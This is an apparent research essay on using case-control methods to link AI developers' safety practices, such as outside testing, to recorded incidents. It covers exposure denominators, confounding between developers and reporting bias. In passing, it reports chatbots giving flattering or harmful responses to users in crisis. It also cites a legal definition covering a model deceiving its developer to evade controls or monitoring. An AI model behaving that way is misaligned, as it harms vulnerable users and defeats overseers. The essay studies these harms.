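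Investigators would also need documents about the organisation. Sidhu and colleagues list records of safeguards, approval procedures, oversight structures and changes made after deployment. These documents would need to be dated, because policies change. OpenAI had banned the suspect's account months before a 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and after the shooting it made its criteria for referring users to the police more flexible. Investigators who relied on the company's current website would record the wrong policy for the time of the shooting.

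### Measuring what developers do

The AI Safety Index grades companies partly on their incidents, so its scores do not measure practice alone. Seven outside reviewers used evidence on 37 indicators to grade the nine companies, and the overall scores run from 0.33 for Mistral to 2.66 for Anthropic on a scale up to 4.3. One indicator, "Major Safety Incidents & Response", covers both a company's record of incidents and how it handled them. According to the institute, real-world harms lowered the grades of companies whose models did well on safety benchmarks. Before this indicator existed, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) attributed much of a fall in the grades for current harms to incidents involving ChatGPT.

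A study that compared these scores with incidents would partly compare incidents with themselves, much as the truck study may have counted some fatal crashes twice. Researchers cannot subtract the indicator, because each reviewer decided how much weight to give it and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. They could leave out the whole "Current Harms" category, which contains the indicator, but they would also lose its coverage of benchmarks, privacy and military use. A rough calculation from the published grades suggests that this would bring xAI (0.65) about level with Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87), so the choice affects the ranking.

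Single indicators are more useful than the total score. The institute documents outside testing before release for the leading models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Of the other five companies, only Z.ai said that it had not commissioned any such testing. xAI's documentation did not specify, and the institute found no public mention of testing at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

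Missing information distorts the odds ratio most when it is more common for controls than for cases. Suppose that outsiders tested the models behind 35% of cases and 50% of controls, which gives an odds ratio of 0.54. If developers keep 30% of these tests secret and investigators count them as absent, the shares fall to 24.5% and 35%, and the odds ratio rises only to 0.60. But if inquiries after the incidents uncover every test of the models behind cases, while 30% of the tests for controls stay hidden, both shares are 35% and the odds ratio is 1.

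Stated commitments are also a poor substitute for conduct, and the institute calls them "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Its reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, for example, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. A study that recorded these pledges as permanent practices would be wrong for part of the period it covered.

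Axios notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. These views could affect the grades, but they should have less effect on answers to factual questions, such as whether outsiders tested a model.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index overlaps less with the outcome, but it measures what companies disclose. IBM scored 95 out of 100, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put in. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports, and the index team prepared those of the other six. Scores can also change when conduct doesn't. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, largely because companies could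 now include previously unpublished information in their reports. It then fell to about 41 in 2025, when the team also changed the indicators and the set of companies.

System cards, which developers publish alongside new models, come closer to what a study needs because each describes one release. They also show that a yes-or-no variable for outside testing would hide important differences. The evidence for Claude Opus 4.7 names only the UK AI Security Institute as an outside tester, while Meta lists eight organisations for its Muse Spark model. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders had finished their tests only after the model was broadly used inside the company, whereas Meta's outside tests were finished before such use. Instead of a yes-or-no variable, a study could record the number of testers, their time and their access. But developers write these cards themselves, and sometimes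 rely on documents about earlier models. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, refers readers to a report on Gemini 3 Pro for details of its evaluations.

Audits would be the closest equivalent of a trooper's inspection, but the institute found no independent review of the safety evaluations for any of the nine companies' leading models. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted report. These audits should give researchers much better evidence of conduct. However, they will check each developer against its own safety framework, so audits of two companies may not measure the same thing.

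At least one study has already linked data on company practices to incidents. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) coded how AI vendors handle vulnerability reports and linked 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 47 of those vendors, a much larger group than nine. It then compared the problems that the policies cover with the problems that occurred. It had no controls, so it could not test whether vendors with better policies had fewer incidents.

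### Within one developer or between several

Even with perfect records, investigators would have to decide whether a case's controls should come from the same developer. If the controls do, the developer's culture, talent and reputation drop out of the conditional logit, provided they affect all its deployments equally. But any practice the developer applies to every deployment drops out too, so no number of such pairs could show its effect.

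If deployment A comes from a developer with the practice and deployment B from one without it, comparing them estimates β + (u_A − u_B), where β is the effect of the practice on the log odds of an incident and u is the effect of everything else about each developer. The data show only their sum. If outside testing has no effect, but the developer that uses it has half the odds of an incident for other reasons, the estimated odds ratio will be 0.5. Adding more developers replaces u_A − u_B with the average difference between developers that test and those that do not. That average is zero only if the two groups are otherwise equally safe.

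Investigators could partly avoid the problems of comparing developers by studying a practice that changed within one of them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has run a new type of mental health evaluation before release since GPT-5.3. Investigators could take accounts involved in serious self-harm as cases, choose similar accounts active on the same day as controls, and compare how many in each group were using a version released before the change. Every account would belong to the same developer, so differences between companies would not confound the comparison. However, the newer versions will differ in other ways, and people who stay on an older model may not be typical users.

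A developer may also do more testing on releases it expects to be riskier. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to arrange independent outside evaluation unless a model is already proven comparably safe or they can't find suitable evaluators. Untested models would then tend to be the safer ones, and testing could look harmful for the same reason that turn lanes did.

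It would make sense to compare releases or customers of the same developer wherever a practice varies between them, and to treat comparisons between developers as much weaker evidence. Comparing releases or customers leaves out some of the practices regulators care about most. A whistleblower policy or a company-wide safety framework covers all of a developer's deployments, so researchers can study it only by comparing companies or looking at changes over time.

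### How far nine developers can go

Comparisons between companies run into a second limit, which is the number of companies. Suppose that four of nine developers have a practice, and that those four turn out to have the four lowest incident rates. If the practice had no effect and each group of four was equally likely to have adopted it, how often would this happen by chance? The number of ways to choose four developers from nine is

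9! / (4! × 5!) = 126

There are 126 ways to choose four of the nine developers, and only one of them gives the four with the lowest incident rates. The probability of choosing that group at random is therefore 1/126, or about 0.008, which is the smallest one-sided p-value the comparison can produce. Counting 10,000 incidents instead of 100 would measure each developer's rate more precisely, but it would not lower this minimum, because there would still be only nine developers.

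The practices in the institute's evidence give these limits:

| Practice | Companies with evidence of it | Ways to choose them | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | 4 of 9 | 126 | 0.008 |
| Published safety framework | 5 of 9 | 126 | 0.008 |
| Leading model's weights kept private | 6 of 9 | 84 | 0.012 |
| Public whistleblower policy | 2 of 9 | 36 | 0.028 |
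| Independent review of safety evaluations | 0 of 9 | 1 | 1 |

These values require a perfect split. If the four developers with outside testing had the lowest, second-lowest, third-lowest and seventh-lowest rates, a standard rank test would give a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 5% threshold. A high rate at one company, even by chance, could therefore make a clear result inconclusive. Independent review can't be tested because none of the companies has it.

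A small p-value would not be conclusive either. The calculation assumes that every set of four companies was equally likely to have adopted the practice. But the four with documented outside testing also have the four highest overall scores in the index, and all four are American-owned. They differ from the rest in many ways besides testing, and studying more incidents would not remove those differences.

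More companies would help, because the smallest possible p-value would be lower. With the 13 in the transparency index, there are 1,716 ways to choose six, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.0006. But those 13 include Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, so their incidents would be hard to compare with those of a general chatbot.

Variation within developers helps more. Suppose each of the nine had one tested and one untested release in service, with similar use. If testing had no effect, the tested release would have the lower incident rate at about half of the developers. The probability that it would have the lower rate at all nine is 1/2⁹, or 0.002, which is a smaller limit than 0.008. Comparing releases from the same developer also controls for that developer's constant characteristics.

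### When many incidents come from one model

The number of incidents can also greatly exaggerate the amount of evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that a system flaw of this kind can cause an entire class of incidents. If such an update harmed 30 people, investigators would learn little more about the developer's testing from the 30 incidents than from one, because all 30 would share the same cause.

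In the invented study of 200 pairs, the odds ratio was 0.54, with an interval of 0.36 to 0.81. But in 30 of the 65 pairs in which only the control had outside testing, the cases might all be deployments of a single untested model with the same flaw. If investigators counted these 30 pairs as one, the discordant pairs would split 35 to 36 instead of 35 to 65, and the odds ratio would be 0.97, so nearly all of the apparent benefit of testing would have come from one model.

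Whether to count them as one incident or 30 is partly a matter of definition, and Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem. Someone estimating how many people a practice might protect has a reason to keep all 30, but the confidence interval must then allow for their common cause. In this example, the usual correction for clustered data widens the interval to about 0.20–1.43, so researchers can no longer rule out that testing makes no difference.

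*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* identifies this lack of independence between incidents on the same platform as a threat to its findings. *Deviant Machines* addresses it by grouping incidents that share an organisation, an environment and a chronology, such as four incidents from Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. Its 18 incidents fall into seven groups, three based on organisation and four on similar behaviour.

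A matched study should record at least three levels of grouping: the flaw or update behind an incident, the model and the developer. Pairs that combine different developers are not independent either, because the same companies recur. If four developers use a practice and five do not, every discordant pair comes from one of only 20 combinations of companies, and each company appears in several of them. The usual corrections for clustering are unreliable with so few groups. Investigators can roughly gauge how much the result depends on any one developer by repeating the analysis nine times, leaving out a different developer each time. If leaving out one company moves the odds ratio from 0.54 to nearly 1, the association comes mostly from that company.

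## Can AI systems be matched on how much and how they are used?

In road traffic, place and time are proxies for most of what matters about exposure. Teoh and colleagues chose their control trucks from the traffic near each crash site, so they could match both the amount and the danger of driving without measuring either.

*Life-threatening motor vehicle crashes in bright sunlight* uses other times, rather than other vehicles, as controls. It compares the weather at each crash with the weather at the same place and hour one week earlier and one week later. The road is identical and the traffic should be similar, but if more people drive on sunny days, some of the extra crashes in sunshine would come from the extra traffic.

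A study in Fiji shows how much it matters to sample controls in proportion to driving. In *Driving following Kava Use and Road Traffic Injuries*, Wainiqolo, Kafoa and colleagues (2016) compared drivers in serious crashes with control drivers to see how many had drunk kava, a sedative drink, in the previous 12 hours. To find controls, they stopped vehicles at 50 randomly chosen road sites. They also counted all the traffic going the same way, and gave each stopped vehicle more weight where they had stopped a smaller share of that traffic. Of the 752 control drivers, 7.2% had drunk kava, but the weighted share was 4.3%. Of the drivers in serious crashes, 22.9% had drunk it. Before adjustment for other factors, the odds ratio is 3.8 without the weights and 6.6 with them.

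Investigators would have to match AI systems separately on how much they are used and how dangerous that use is. Two people can send requests to the same model in the same second, one for a pasta recipe and the other for help in a suicidal crisis.

### What to count

Several measures could take the place of miles driven:

| Measure | Where it fits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Consumer chatbots | Some people send one message a week and others send hundreds |
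| Conversations | Harmful advice | Subject, length, and harm that builds up over months |
| Agent tasks | Coding and office agents | A task can take seconds or a whole day |
| Hours of unsupervised action | Agents with access to tools | How much damage the agent could do |
| Decisions about people | Hiring, lending, medicine | How far the decision depended on the AI |

The choice of denominator can change the result considerably. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gives three options for health care: every output of the AI system, every decision in which a clinician responds to its recommendation, and every patient encounter in which it is active. A hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, most of which no clinician sees. Suppose two hospitals each treat 10,000 patients with AI support and each have ten harmful errors. If one system produces 200 outputs per patient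 and the other 20, the first has 5 errors per million outputs and the second has 50. The first looks ten times safer only because it produces more outputs.

None of these measures shows who the users are or what they have at stake. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording people's access to AI, which tools they use, how often, for what purpose and how much they depend on them. It also analyses a survey of 1,163 American adults, in which 30% of Black respondents used AI for health, compared with 16% of White and 9% of Hispanic respondents. The groups were small, so these figures are only suggestive, but two products with equal numbers of users could give very different amounts of health advice if they attract different people.

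Investigators also have to avoid matching on measures of use that the practice itself changes. Human approval of an agent's actions, for example, works partly by reducing the time the agent spends acting unsupervised, so a study of approval should not match on hours of unsupervised action. Matching on the task the customer assigned would be better, because the task is fixed before anyone approves an action.

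### Harms without a denominator

Santoro calls the lack of exposure data the "denominator problem". The numerator of a harm rate is the number of harms, and the denominator is the number of opportunities for harm. If reported AI harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or people may be using AI twice as much.

According to Santoro, this problem mostly doesn't affect self-driving cars because companies record their miles. Hiring is harder. He cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but this doesn't show how many individual hiring decisions AI influenced. Employers don't have to disclose that number, and no regulator collects it. For deepfakes, people don't even agree on whether to count the fake files, the people who see them or the situations in which they could do harm.

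Researchers have tried proxies for use, some of them very weak. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses autonomous miles recorded in California. For deepfakes, it uses the stars that users of GitHub, a site for sharing software, gave to eight popular deepfake programs, with each star counting half as much after two years. But a star is closer to a bookmark than a record of use, and a fraudster can use a paid deepfake app without visiting GitHub.

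*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of AI use with an index of incidents and finds that use is rising substantially faster than incidents. Consumer products dominate the usage index, but the paper focuses mainly on business use and agents. If chatbot use grew faster than agent use, the comparison could make agents look safer than they are. The incident index mixes near misses with actual harm, and both indexes have only three annual data points.

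### Why a sample can replace the total

It is easy to conclude that nobody can study AI incidents properly until companies publish their total use. That is true of rates, but a case-control study needs only a sample of the use. Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2012), in *Case–control studies: basic concepts*, explain this with a town of 120,000 young women, of whom 40,000 take the contraceptive pill. In one year, eight women on the pill and four others have a first heart attack. The rate ratio is

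(8 / 40,000) ÷ (4 / 80,000) = 4

An investigator who doesn't know how many women take the pill can ask a random sample of 600. On average, 200 will take it and 400 will not, which gives

(8 / 4) ÷ (200 / 400) = 4

The sample only has to show the ratio of use to non-use. Pearce (2026) writes in *Collapsibility in case-control studies* that researchers now normally choose controls this way, from the time during which people are at risk.

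For AI, the sample has to come from a record of use, not just a list of customers. Suppose half of 1,000 deployments have monitoring and handle four times as many conversations as the others, and monitoring makes no difference to the risk in each conversation. The monitored deployments will then have 80% of the incidents.

| Controls drawn from | Cases with monitoring | Controls with monitoring | Odds ratio |
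|---|---|---|---|
| A list of deployments | 80% | 50% | 4 |
| A log of conversations | 80% | 80% | 1 |

The list makes useless monitoring look very harmful, because it gives a busy deployment no more weight than an idle one.

The same approach works for hours of unsupervised action. Vandenbroucke and Pearce describe a study of phone use and car accidents in which the controls are moments when somebody was driving. An investigator could pick random moments and sample from the agents that were running unsupervised at each one. An agent that runs for six hours would be 360 times as likely to be running at a random moment as one that runs for a minute.

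Comparisons between developers also require each developer to supply the same fraction of its conversations as controls and to define a conversation the same way. If developer A handles a billion conversations a week and developer B handles 100 million, sampling one in a million gives 1,000 controls from A and 100 from B. Taking 500 from each would make their use look equal and put the odds ratio off by a factor of ten. Anyone who knows the fraction and the number of controls can work out a developer's total, even if the developer doesn't announce it, so companies that keep their usage secret might agree only if a third party combined the samples.

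### Who holds the logs

Only developers and the organisations that deploy their systems have these logs. Parikh and colleagues contrast this with research on drugs and pollution, where mandatory reporting gives researchers independent access to data. They also warn that platform logs leave out everyone who does not use the product. This matters little in a study of harm to users, because non-users could not have become cases. But someone whose loan application was rejected by an AI system may never have used the system, so a study of such cases would have to draw its controls from the lender's record of decisions.

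Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the company with the best exposure data often has an interest in the result. Their example is Waymo, whose own mileage data made it possible to compare its cars with human drivers. They do not think this invalidates such studies, but they ask for open definitions and, where feasible, independent replication. As a further safeguard, the investigator in a case-control study could draw the random numbers that select conversations from the developer's log. The developer could still leave conversations out of the log, so an auditor would have to check that it was complete.

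### What outsiders can estimate

Mengesha and colleagues try to manage without logs. They estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. If harm grows faster than exposure, the use of AI has become more dangerous. If it grows more slowly, each use has become safer, even though the total harm may have risen. They rank the evidence for each estimate in four tiers:

1. A direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
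2. An estimate that combines several partial sources.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. No estimate. Mengesha and colleagues abstain if the range spans more than two orders of magnitude, a factor of 100, or if the experts cannot agree.

The weaker of the two estimates determines their confidence in the result.

Their main case study covers conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as a harm if the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. Using a language model to search the AI Incident Database, they counted two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The two harms in 2024 were individual suicides, while nearly all of the 2025 count came from two entries that each covered many conversations. One of these entries was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users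 show signs of suicidal thinking. The counts therefore don't show that harm rose at least 5,000-fold.

Mengesha and colleagues used these counts only as lower bounds. For their main estimates, they scaled ChatGPT's weekly users to all chatbots and to the United States, which gave about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and they applied this rate to their user estimates. They also used OpenAI's data to estimate the share of poor responses at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

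| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a poor response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

They classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is rising while harm per use falls. When they simulated the uncertainty in their estimates, this label received 58.6% of the weight and "unclassifiable" received 31.6%.

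The yearly totals don't show how sharply the number of poor responses changed within 2025. Between January 2024 and December 2025, the estimated number of users rose about sevenfold, while the share of poor responses fell by a factor of 7.5. On these assumptions, chatbots gave about as many poor responses in December 2025 as in January 2024, although the total for 2025 was much higher than for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

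The estimates also rely heavily on one company's figures. Mengesha and colleagues applied the 0.15% that OpenAI published in October 2025 to both years and all chatbots. The estimated tripling of exposure therefore reflects only growth in users and would miss any change in what people talk about. The fall in harm per conversation comes entirely from OpenAI's figures on its own models. This method may be good enough for a rough national trend, but it can't help anyone compare developers, because it assumes that their users and responses are all alike.

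If a source misses half of all conversations every year, it can still show how much use has changed, because the error cancels when one year's count is divided by another's. In a comparison between two companies, the error cancels only if the source misses the same share of each company's conversations. Even comparisons over time often fail for lack of data. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or for deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not report their attempts.

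### Equal users, unequal danger

The usage figures that companies publish are even less suitable for matching. OpenAI reports weekly users and Google reports monthly users of Gemini. If 100 million people use a chatbot every day, it has 100 million users whether they are counted weekly or monthly. If 400 million people each use a second chatbot once a month, it has 400 million monthly users but only about 100 million in a typical week. The second chatbot looks as large as the first if its developer publishes weekly users and four times as large if it publishes monthly users, but the first handles at least seven times as many conversations.

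Neither figure shows what people used the chatbot for. OpenAI's 0.15% is a rare exception. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that it meant about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, and notes that OpenAI called its numbers rough estimates. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Google had published no such share for Gemini as of May 2026. They also warn that character chatbots, which have far fewer users, are popular with teenagers and tend to validate what users think. The share of conversations about a crisis could plausibly be much higher on those chatbots.

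Suppose two chatbots each have 100 million weekly users. Chatbot A is a general assistant with the same rate of crisis conversations as OpenAI's (0.15%), and chatbot B is a companion app with ten times that rate. B's developer had outsiders test how the chatbot responds to people in crisis, and this halved the risk in each crisis conversation. All the numbers except the 0.15% are invented.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
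|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of crisis responses | No | Yes |
| Weekly users | 100 million | 100 million |
| Crisis conversations per week | 150,000 | 1.5 million |
| Serious incidents per 100,000 crisis conversations | 2 | 1 |
| Serious incidents per week | 3 | 15 |

If investigators draw controls from all users, half the controls will come from each chatbot. The odds ratio for testing is then (15/3) ÷ (1/1) = 5, so testing appears to multiply the odds of an incident by five. If they draw controls from crisis conversations, ten controls will come from B for each one from A. The odds ratio is then (15/3) ÷ (10/1) = 0.5, which is the true effect.

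The investigators therefore have to find the crisis conversations in the logs, and a random sample will contain very few (about 15 among 10,000 of A's weekly users). Searching the logs with an automated classifier and then sampling from the results would be more efficient. But if each developer uses its own classifier, and B's detects only half of its crisis conversations while A's detects them all, the ratio of controls falls from ten to five and the odds ratio rises to 1. The effect of testing would disappear because the two companies label conversations differently. To avoid this, investigators would have to run the same classifier on both logs and check by hand how many crisis conversations it misses for each chatbot.

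## Do recorded incidents track harm or reporting?

A case-control study can use only recorded cases. Researchers mostly find AI incidents through news stories, and a developer's practices can affect whether a failure reaches the news. If recorded incidents over-represent developers with a particular practice, even perfectly matching the controls on exposure will not correct the estimate.

### Where the cases come from

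Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group reports of the same event under one numbered incident. By mid-November 2026, the incident numbers on its front page had reached 1828. The list is growing faster. According to a roundup by Atherton, the editors added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026. They added 148 between May and July 2026 and roughly 210 in the next three and a half months.

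These totals partly reflect what the editors chose to research. Atherton (2026), the editor who wrote *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against reading clusters of entries as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country or at a company. After noticing reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo, he searched the local press for earlier ones. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Another entry added in those months concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021.

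The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is about ten times as large because software collects its entries from news articles. It listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026, up from about 17,048 in mid-September. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and the software applies the term broadly. Entries from two days in November include Norway's limits on new data centres, Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components, and a forecast of job losses in Germany. An investigator studying serious incidents would have to discard much of the list.

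The choice of source can largely determine which cases a study contains. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* took 1,143 of its 1,331 incidents from the OECD's monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database.

The AI Incident Tracker, an MIT project, adds no cases of its own but uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's reports by type and severity of harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two experts independently rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement score was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Several language models agreed with the experts' final joint ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, so automation may not be the main problem. Many reports leave out the information needed to judge how serious the harm was.

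Incident reports often leave out who built the system. In an older version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the developer is unknown for almost half of reported incidents. A family that loses money to a voice-cloning scam, for example, will rarely learn which program produced the voice. Investigators can't look up the practices of an unknown developer, so they would have to drop these incidents, and the remaining cases would come disproportionately from famous products.

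### Media reports and mandatory reports

Self-driving cars are a rare case where news coverage can be compared with a more complete record. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated July 2014 to February 2025, with these reports.

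The two records overlap from January 2019. In that period, the database never had more than four incidents in a month and had none in 54% of months. Companies reported up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers also used each record to assign every month to a phase, such as "rapid expansion". The two sets of labels agreed in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore

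(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

This is barely better than chance, but it compares monthly labels, not individual crashes. Companies must report even a scratched bumper, which no newspaper will cover, so the database could contain every serious crash and still score badly. The result does show that a count of media-reported incidents is a poor guide to the number of collisions. Reading the stories was more useful, because the researchers could tell from the database alone roughly when the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise had started driving in California and when Cruise had stopped.

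Reports of self-driving incidents came an average of 170 days after the incident, while the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. A study that stopped collecting cases soon after the end of a year would miss many of that year's incidents that were reported late, and would probably miss more from developers that take a long time to find or admit their failures.

### What the law requires companies to report

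Few AI products have anything like California's collision reports. The main legal duties for other AI systems are recent, and some do not apply yet:

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The company that develops the system or sells it under its own name | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, probably December 2027 or August 2028 |
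| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of the most capable models | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same developers as in California | 72 hours | January 2027 |

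The AI Act has the broadest definition. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets out the reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The company must report an incident once it has established that its system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. Before it tells the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. That rule would help investigators determine the system's condition before the incident.

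The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the reporting duty. But according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their developers change them substantially. If older systems had less outside testing, the absence of their incidents from the records would make testing look less effective than it is.

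The separate duty for the most capable general-purpose models already applies. Its code of practice, which developers can sign to show compliance, also covers serious security breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights, with a five-day reporting deadline.

California's law covers much less. A "critical safety incident" is one of the following:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis by the California Legislature describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage
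- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A chatbot encouraging one person's suicide would probably not qualify as a serious incident, but a model deceiving its developer could qualify even if it harmed no one, though only if the developer noticed the deception.

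New York's governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that align the state's RAISE Act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents remains stricter than California's 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), published when the governor signed the original bill, companies in New York would also have to report incidents that they reasonably believe have occurred, while California requires reports only of definite ones.

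Outside researchers will see little of these incident reports. Article 73 of the EU AI Act sends reports to national authorities, the EU's AI Office and the Commission, but it does not require anyone to publish them. In California, developers and members of the public submit reports confidentially through a portal on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's emergency services office, Cal OES. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, and from 2027 the office will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, which can't be used to link an incident to a developer's practices. Even the office may learn little about causes, because a report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack.

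All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so a company that does not look for failures will have fewer to report. Companies also have a reason not to write failures down, because a written record of harm can become evidence against them in court, as McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. He had hoped that companies and governments would contribute to a shared collection of incidents, but eight years later they mostly have not. He notes that many companies collect complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

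### How uneven recording changes the odds ratio

Suppose that a₁ incidents involve systems with some practice and a₀ involve systems without it. Among the controls, b₁ have the practice and b₀ do not. The true odds ratio is

(a₁ / a₀) ÷ (b₁ / b₀)

Now suppose that an incident has a probability r₁ of entering the records if the system had the practice, and r₀ if it did not. Investigators will find r₁a₁ and r₀a₀ cases on average, so the odds ratio they observe is

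(r₁a₁ / r₀a₀) ÷ (b₁ / b₀) = (r₁ / r₀) × true odds ratio

In this invented example, outside testing is associated with 46% lower odds of an incident, but testing also doubles the chance that an incident enters the records:

| | With outside testing | Without | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 500 | 500 | |
| All incidents | 350 | 650 | 0.54 |
| Recorded incidents | 280 (80%) | 260 (40%) | 1.08 |

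A useful practice now looks slightly harmful. Matching does not correct this. In the earlier example with 200 pairs, the 35 and 65 discordant pairs would shrink to 28 and 26, whose ratio is also 1.08. Collecting more cases would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.

Unrecorded incidents do not bias the odds ratio if the same share goes unrecorded in both groups. If the records contained only one incident in ten from each group, the odds ratio would still be 0.54, though less precise. Matching on country and month also removes the effect of reporting differences between countries or months, but not the effect of recording differences between developers or deployments within a matched set.

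Differences in how often incidents are recorded can build up in stages. Someone has to notice the harm and connect it to an AI system, someone has to make it public, and a reader has to be able to tell which developer was involved. If incidents involving tested systems are 26% more likely than others to get through each stage, they will enter the records twice as often, since 1.26³ is about 2.0.

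Differences in reporting can hide small effects more easily than large ones. A practice with a true odds ratio of 0.54 appears to have no effect if incidents that occur with the practice are 1.86 times as likely to be recorded as those that occur without it. If the true odds ratio is 0.8, incidents with the practice need only be 1.25 times as likely to be recorded.

The two errors would cancel if developers that commission tests were also twice as willing to supply controls, but investigators would have no good reason to expect this.

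### Hospitals that look for blood clots find more of them

Hospitals have had this problem with blood clots after surgery. Many clots cause no obvious symptoms, so a hospital finds them only if it scans for them. In *Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure*, Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) compared scans and recorded clots at about 2,800 American hospitals. The quarter of hospitals that scanned least did 32 scans per 1,000 surgical patients and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000. The quarter that scanned most did 167 scans per 1,000 and recorded 13.5 clots. The clot rates are adjusted for how ill the patients were.

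If patients at both groups of hospitals had the same risk, the hospitals that scanned more were 2.7 times as likely to record a clot when one occurred. Some of the difference in recorded clots may be real, because doctors order more scans when they suspect more clots. But hospitals that gave preventive treatment more consistently also had slightly higher recorded clot rates, and the treatment is unlikely to have caused clots. Judging hospitals by their recorded clots could easily have penalised the more careful ones.

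AI developers that look for failures can seem worse than those that don't. For example, Mengesha and colleagues' count of harmful chatbot conversations relied partly on figures that OpenAI had published about its own users, while Google had published no such figures for Gemini. Comparing the two companies by such a count would have made OpenAI look far more dangerous, partly because it had measured the problem and published the result.

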